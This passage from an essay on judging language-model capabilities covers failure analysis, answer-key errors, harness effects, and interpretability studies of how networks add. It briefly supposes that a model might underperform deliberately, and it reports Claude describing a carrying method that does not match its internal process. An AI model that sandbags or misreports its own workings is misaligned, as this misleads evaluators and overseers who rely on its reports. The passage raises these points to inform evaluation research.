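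Occasional slips may explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, will complete 31 moves about 73% of the time but 255 moves, the number for eight disks, only about 8% of the time. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would fall steeply even if its accuracy on each move stayed the same. If so, a system that caught the slips should solve much larger puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a small model for one move at a time, took repeated votes on each move, and completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

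That result depended partly on the code around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. The harness divided up the task, kept track of the disks and counted the votes, and the prompts explained the strategy. The experiment is good evidence that the model could choose the next move reliably enough for voting to remove the errors, but it is not evidence that the model could plan and carry out the whole solution by itself. Similarly, Lawsen's programs show that the models knew a textbook procedure and could express it in code, which is a different ability from following it for a thousand moves.

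### One model with two scores, and a faulty answer key

A single setting can change a model's score. On the scrambled-alphabet puzzles with steps of one letter, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at low reasoning effort and 99.2% at high effort. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model. Long and colleagues ran the other four models, including Kimi-K3, only at their default settings. Kimi-K3's 90.5% falls between GPT-5.4's two scores, so which model scores higher depends on GPT-5.4's setting. Kimi-K3 might also have scored higher at a different setting.

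A change of harness is harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of puzzle games with a standard harness and all of them with one adapted to it. The higher score can be credited to the model alone if the adapted harness only removed an obstacle, for example by saving the model's notes between moves, but not if it gave hints about the puzzles. Comparing the higher score with a rival model's score on the standard harness would also be unfair.

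Sometimes the marking is wrong. Suppose a physicist writes the answer key for 50 hard problems and makes a mistake in one of them. A model that solves that problem correctly will lose two percentage points for disagreeing with the key.

As models approach the level of the experts who write the answers, a growing share of apparent failures will probably come from mistakes in the answer key. Testers who recheck only the answers marked wrong can inflate a score, because they will miss incorrect answers that match an incorrect key. Rechecking a sample of the answers marked right would guard against this.

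### When to accept an excuse

With so many possible obstacles, someone determined to defend a model's capability could explain away every failure. Lampinen notes that critics of linguists' distinction between competence and performance have similarly objected that claims about competence are essentially impossible to refute. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a failure counts against a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having that capacity. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what makes an explanation good.

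An excuse for a failure should count only if it predicts conditions in which the model will succeed, and the model does succeed in them. For example, models once commonly failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the way models read text. A model might receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. If that is the cause, the model should do better when the tester puts a space between the letters, which usually makes each one a separate token. It should also have trouble with other tasks that involve letters inside words, but not with counting the words in a short list. If the model still miscounts the separated letters, some other cause is needed to excuse that failure.

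The new conditions must not supply the answer, or success will not be evidence of the capability. This is why Lampinen's examples without nested sentences matter, and why the strategy in Meyerson and colleagues' prompts limits what their result shows. The tester should also change one thing at a time where possible. In the successful analogy test, GPT-4 could both run code and explain itself, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two it had been missing.

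An alternative explanation may also cover only some of the failures. The output limit explains failures on the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks but not with eight, so a tester who accepts this explanation should remove only the larger puzzles from the score.

The same approach works for refusals. If a model declines a request because of its safety training, it should still do well on harmless tasks that need the same skills. Success supports this explanation, while failure suggests that the model may also lack the skills. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case ordinary changes to the prompt may not restore its best performance.

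### When failure becomes evidence of inability

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability. The tester then tries a remedy, such as adding worked examples, that would restore success 70% of the time if the model had the capability. If the model still fails, the probability that it has the capability drops from 50% to about 23%. After three such remedies fail independently, the probability is below 3%.

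Remedies are rarely independent, though. Ten rewordings of a question may all leave the model too few tokens to reason, and then ten failures provide little more evidence than one. It is better to try different kinds of remedies, such as providing examples, a larger token budget, a simpler answer format, or a tool for any step that isn't part of the capability. The tester should also check the answer key and confirm that the problems have solutions.

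If a model still fails when given worked examples, this is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability when such examples have restored success in a comparable model known to have it. The evidence is weak if the remedy has never been seen to help any model. The wrong answers should also be real attempts at the task, since even a hundred refusals or copied numbers don't show that the model tried and failed.

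The conclusion should be no broader than the testing supports. A few hours of testing can show that ordinary users are unlikely to get a result from a model, but a developer deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous model has to consider people who will spend months trying to get it.

The search for another cause can be short when the task is simple. The model described earlier adds each column of digits but never carries, so it answers 52 to 27 + 35. Suppose a tester removes every stray number from the prompt, shows the model several sums with the carrying written out, and gives it ample space to work through the problem. If it still answers 52, and makes the same mistake whenever a sum requires carrying, the best explanation is that it can't carry. Anyone who disagrees should name a condition the tester hasn't tried and predict what the model will answer under it.

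## Evidence from inside the model

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only seen a person's answers for numbers below 57 can't tell whether that person is adding or using quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this puzzle to language models by testing them on sums with more digits than those in their training examples. Such a test can detect some false rules, but a model that passes could still be following a rule that differs from addition only on sums longer than those tested.

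Real models do fail at addition past a certain length. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on sums of two numbers of up to 30 digits. The larger model got at most 2% right at every length from 17 digits up, and the smaller one did as badly from 9 digits up. An AI agent then wrote an addition procedure directly into the models' parameters. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten sessions the altered models got every test sum right at every length up to 30. A copy of the larger model trained more conventionally on the same practice material still lost accuracy as the numbers grew. A test on short sums is therefore only indirect evidence of which kind of procedure a model contains.

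### Reading, switching off and replacing

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, each containing attention heads and neurons. Neurons are simple units that respond more or less strongly to their input. Researchers with access to the parameters can record all of this activity, but it consists of unlabelled numbers.

One way to interpret the numbers inside a model is to train a simple program to predict something from them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and tried to predict the answer from its internal state at each layer. They could do so with high accuracy only at the last token, and only from about the middle layer onward.

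A model may contain information that a researcher can read but that plays no part in the model's answer. Yetman points out that a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses it to navigate. He therefore counts an internal state as representing something only if, among other conditions, it helps to cause the behaviour in question.

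To test for causes, researchers can switch off a component and see whether the answers get worse, as Liu did with the attention heads that copy numbers. They can also replace an internal state with one from a different prompt and check whether the output changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the activity that stood for Texas and added activity that stood for California, it answered "Sacramento".

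Replacing a component usually gives stronger evidence than switching it off. A model may get worse after losing a component only because researchers have damaged it, but damage alone would be unlikely to make the model output the capital of California. The same logic applies when researchers change the 57 in a prompt to 61 and check whether the model outputs 61.

### A general procedure hidden by memorised answers

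*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of how a network adds. The researchers trained a very small, one-layer network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. They used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

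The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

By then, the network was adding by rotation. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with the trigonometric identities taught in school. For the sum of *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score that was approximately a weighted sum of five terms of the form

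cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

When *c* is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1, their highest value. A wrong answer may give high values for some of the cosines but not all five, so the right answer gets the highest total. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the scores, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

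They then went back through the training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on the training pairs without them. The results divided the training into three phases.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation procedure forms | Still low |
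| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

A tester who saw only the scores after 9,000 passes would have concluded that the network had memorised its training pairs and learned nothing general. Millière and Rathkopf use this case as an example of what they call mechanistic interference, in which a model has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. They compare it to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere.

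Interference probably doesn't explain the whole delay. The results with only the five frequencies kept improving during the last phase, so the rotation procedure itself was still getting better. No one could have used those frequencies during training to bring out the hidden procedure, because Nanda and colleagues identified them from the finished network. Rewording the question was also impossible, since the input was just two numbers and an equals sign. After 9,000 passes, the network had most of what it needed for modular addition, but it still wouldn't reliably succeed on new pairs under any ordinary condition.

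### Two procedures with the same answers

Another network can solve the same kind of problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Some used the Clock procedure, which adds angles much as Nanda's network did. Others used the Pizza procedure, which works with the point halfway between the two numbers.

An ordinary clock face shows why the halfway point is useful. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4 in clock arithmetic. For each pair, the midpoint of a straight line between the two numbers lies on the line from the centre of the clock to 2. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

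The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. The network used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that was difficult on one circle was easier on another. With only one circle left, a Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right.

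The complete Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues compared both had perfect accuracy, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. They differed in how strongly they favoured the right answer. This depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network, and much less in the Clock network. The difference doesn't matter if the question is whether the networks can add on this clock, because both can, using different methods.

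Millière and Rathkopf also cite this study as evidence that several procedures in one network may interfere with each other. Interference is possible, but the parallel circles corrected one another's errors, so the study is better evidence of procedures that help each other.

### Addition by many small rules

Nanda and Zhong trained their networks only on modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues studied general language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text: two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They replaced the internal states of one component at a time with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured whether the probability moved from the original problem's answer to the other problem's answer.

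Nikankin and colleagues identified parts of Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of its arithmetic performance by their measure. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers call this collection of simple rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

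The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which a rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because each problem involves several rules, and the others still favoured the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a problem.

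The same method can help show whether a wrong answer was a real attempt. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The model had plenty of rules for the problems it got wrong, and slightly more neurons should have applied to them than to the others, but together those neurons gave the right answer a slightly weaker push. The model therefore seems to have been doing arithmetic on these problems, but badly, so the errors should count against its ability. This evidence is only suggestive, because both the difference and the sample were small.

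### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, similarly splits addition between two paths. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92. The other works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results and outputs 95.

Neither path gives the sum by itself, but together they can give it exactly. If the estimate of 92 is wrong by no more than 4, the sum must be between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. This works for any two-digit sum, because nine consecutive numbers never include two with the same last digit.

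This simplified account also predicts that if the estimate is too far off, the answer will have the right last digit but will usually be wrong by 10. For example, an estimate of 88 would lead to 85 instead of 95. A model that never carries would also answer 85. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could try sums that need no carrying, such as 31 + 54. The model that never carries would get these right, while a model with poor estimates would sometimes be wrong by 10 on them too.

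When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of that method in its internal activity, which showed the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text but learned to add separately. Its description is good evidence that it knows the school method but poor evidence of how it got the answer. For the same reason, a tester who suspects that a model copied a number can't find out for sure by asking it.

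The part of the model that handles 6 + 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity for 6 + 9 with the activity for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had apparently learned a piece of addition that it could use in many settings, which is hard to explain as memory of particular sums.

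### Whether small rules can amount to an ability

Harding and Sharadin would say that a model can add even if it does so by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit. On their account, the method only has to give the right answer throughout the range the capability covers, as with Kevin's rule of thumb for vases.

On this view, the main question about a method is where it stops working. A model can add two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. For two twelve-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within 4 of a sum that may exceed a trillion, which is nearly as hard as finding the sum itself. Evidence that a model adds two-digit numbers this way is therefore no reason to expect it to add long ones, unless it can break them into short sums and write out the steps. Llama3-8B made some mistakes even on numbers up to 1,000, so its rules gave it only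 partial ability over that range.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model does as well as people or better. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible a method is rather than on how closely it resembles the human one.

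They consider the reply that human thought should be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They accept human thought as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included the physical details of how people carry it out, no computer could have that ability whatever it did, and experiments would be irrelevant.

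The two accounts seem to disagree about memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model relying on a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't deal with new cases. But a table of all two-digit sums would cover every two-digit case, and Harding and Sharadin would say that a model using it has the limited ability to add two-digit numbers. Their answer fits how we talk about people. Most adults remember that 6 and 9 make 15 instead of working it out, and we still say they can add single digits.

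The opposing view is that the right process matters in itself. Yetman describes some researchers and philosophers who think that no amount of success would show genuine thought in language models, because the models succeed in the wrong way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to models but also treats the process as important. It describes the change in Nanda's network as a move from memorisation to "principled understanding", because the network had learned the principle behind all the facts it had stored.

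Some capabilities are defined partly by how a model reaches its answers. A model that reached every correct moral verdict without responding to the morally relevant considerations would lack moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it. Their definition specifies which considerations must affect the answer but doesn't require a brain, so it isn't chauvinistic. Addition doesn't require a particular process. We teach children to carry because it works for numbers of any length, and any other method that did the same would also be a way of adding. Evidence about how a model adds is valuable mainly because it helps to predict the model's answers to untested sums.

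### What internal evidence can't show

A clear structure inside a network may have little to do with its answers. Besides the three circles that one Pizza network mainly used, Zhong and colleagues found three more. The first three alone were enough to get 99.7% of the sums right, compared with only 16.7% for the extra three. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles were useful early in training and then fell out of use. Someone who found only those circles might have built a convincing but mistaken account of how the network added. Millière and Rathkopf warn about this risk in general, and add that researchers may see human-like methods in a model because they are looking for them.

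Failing to find a structure is weak evidence too that the model lacks it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried two ways of altering the internal activity that might represent a carried digit. Neither supported a simple account of how the model carries, but the paper cautions that the information about the carried digit could still be there. Similarly, if switching off a component has no effect, other components may have made up for the loss.

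Part of the procedure may also be in the text the model writes. In another experiment from the same paper, a model wrote solutions to 100 sums. It then got 19% of the answers right when given the first two-thirds of its own solution, and 89% when given the whole solution. The complete solutions usually contained the answer, so some of that increase could come from copying. Even so, a study that examines only the step that produces the final answer could miss most of the calculation.

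It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to other models. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with a single task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since developed a mathematical theory of how such networks learn to add by rotation, but it covers only two-layer networks. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and they warn that their results might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

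Commercial models are even harder to study because outside testers usually can't see their internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked for the company that made it. Even with full access, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say those explanations cover a small part of what the model was doing.
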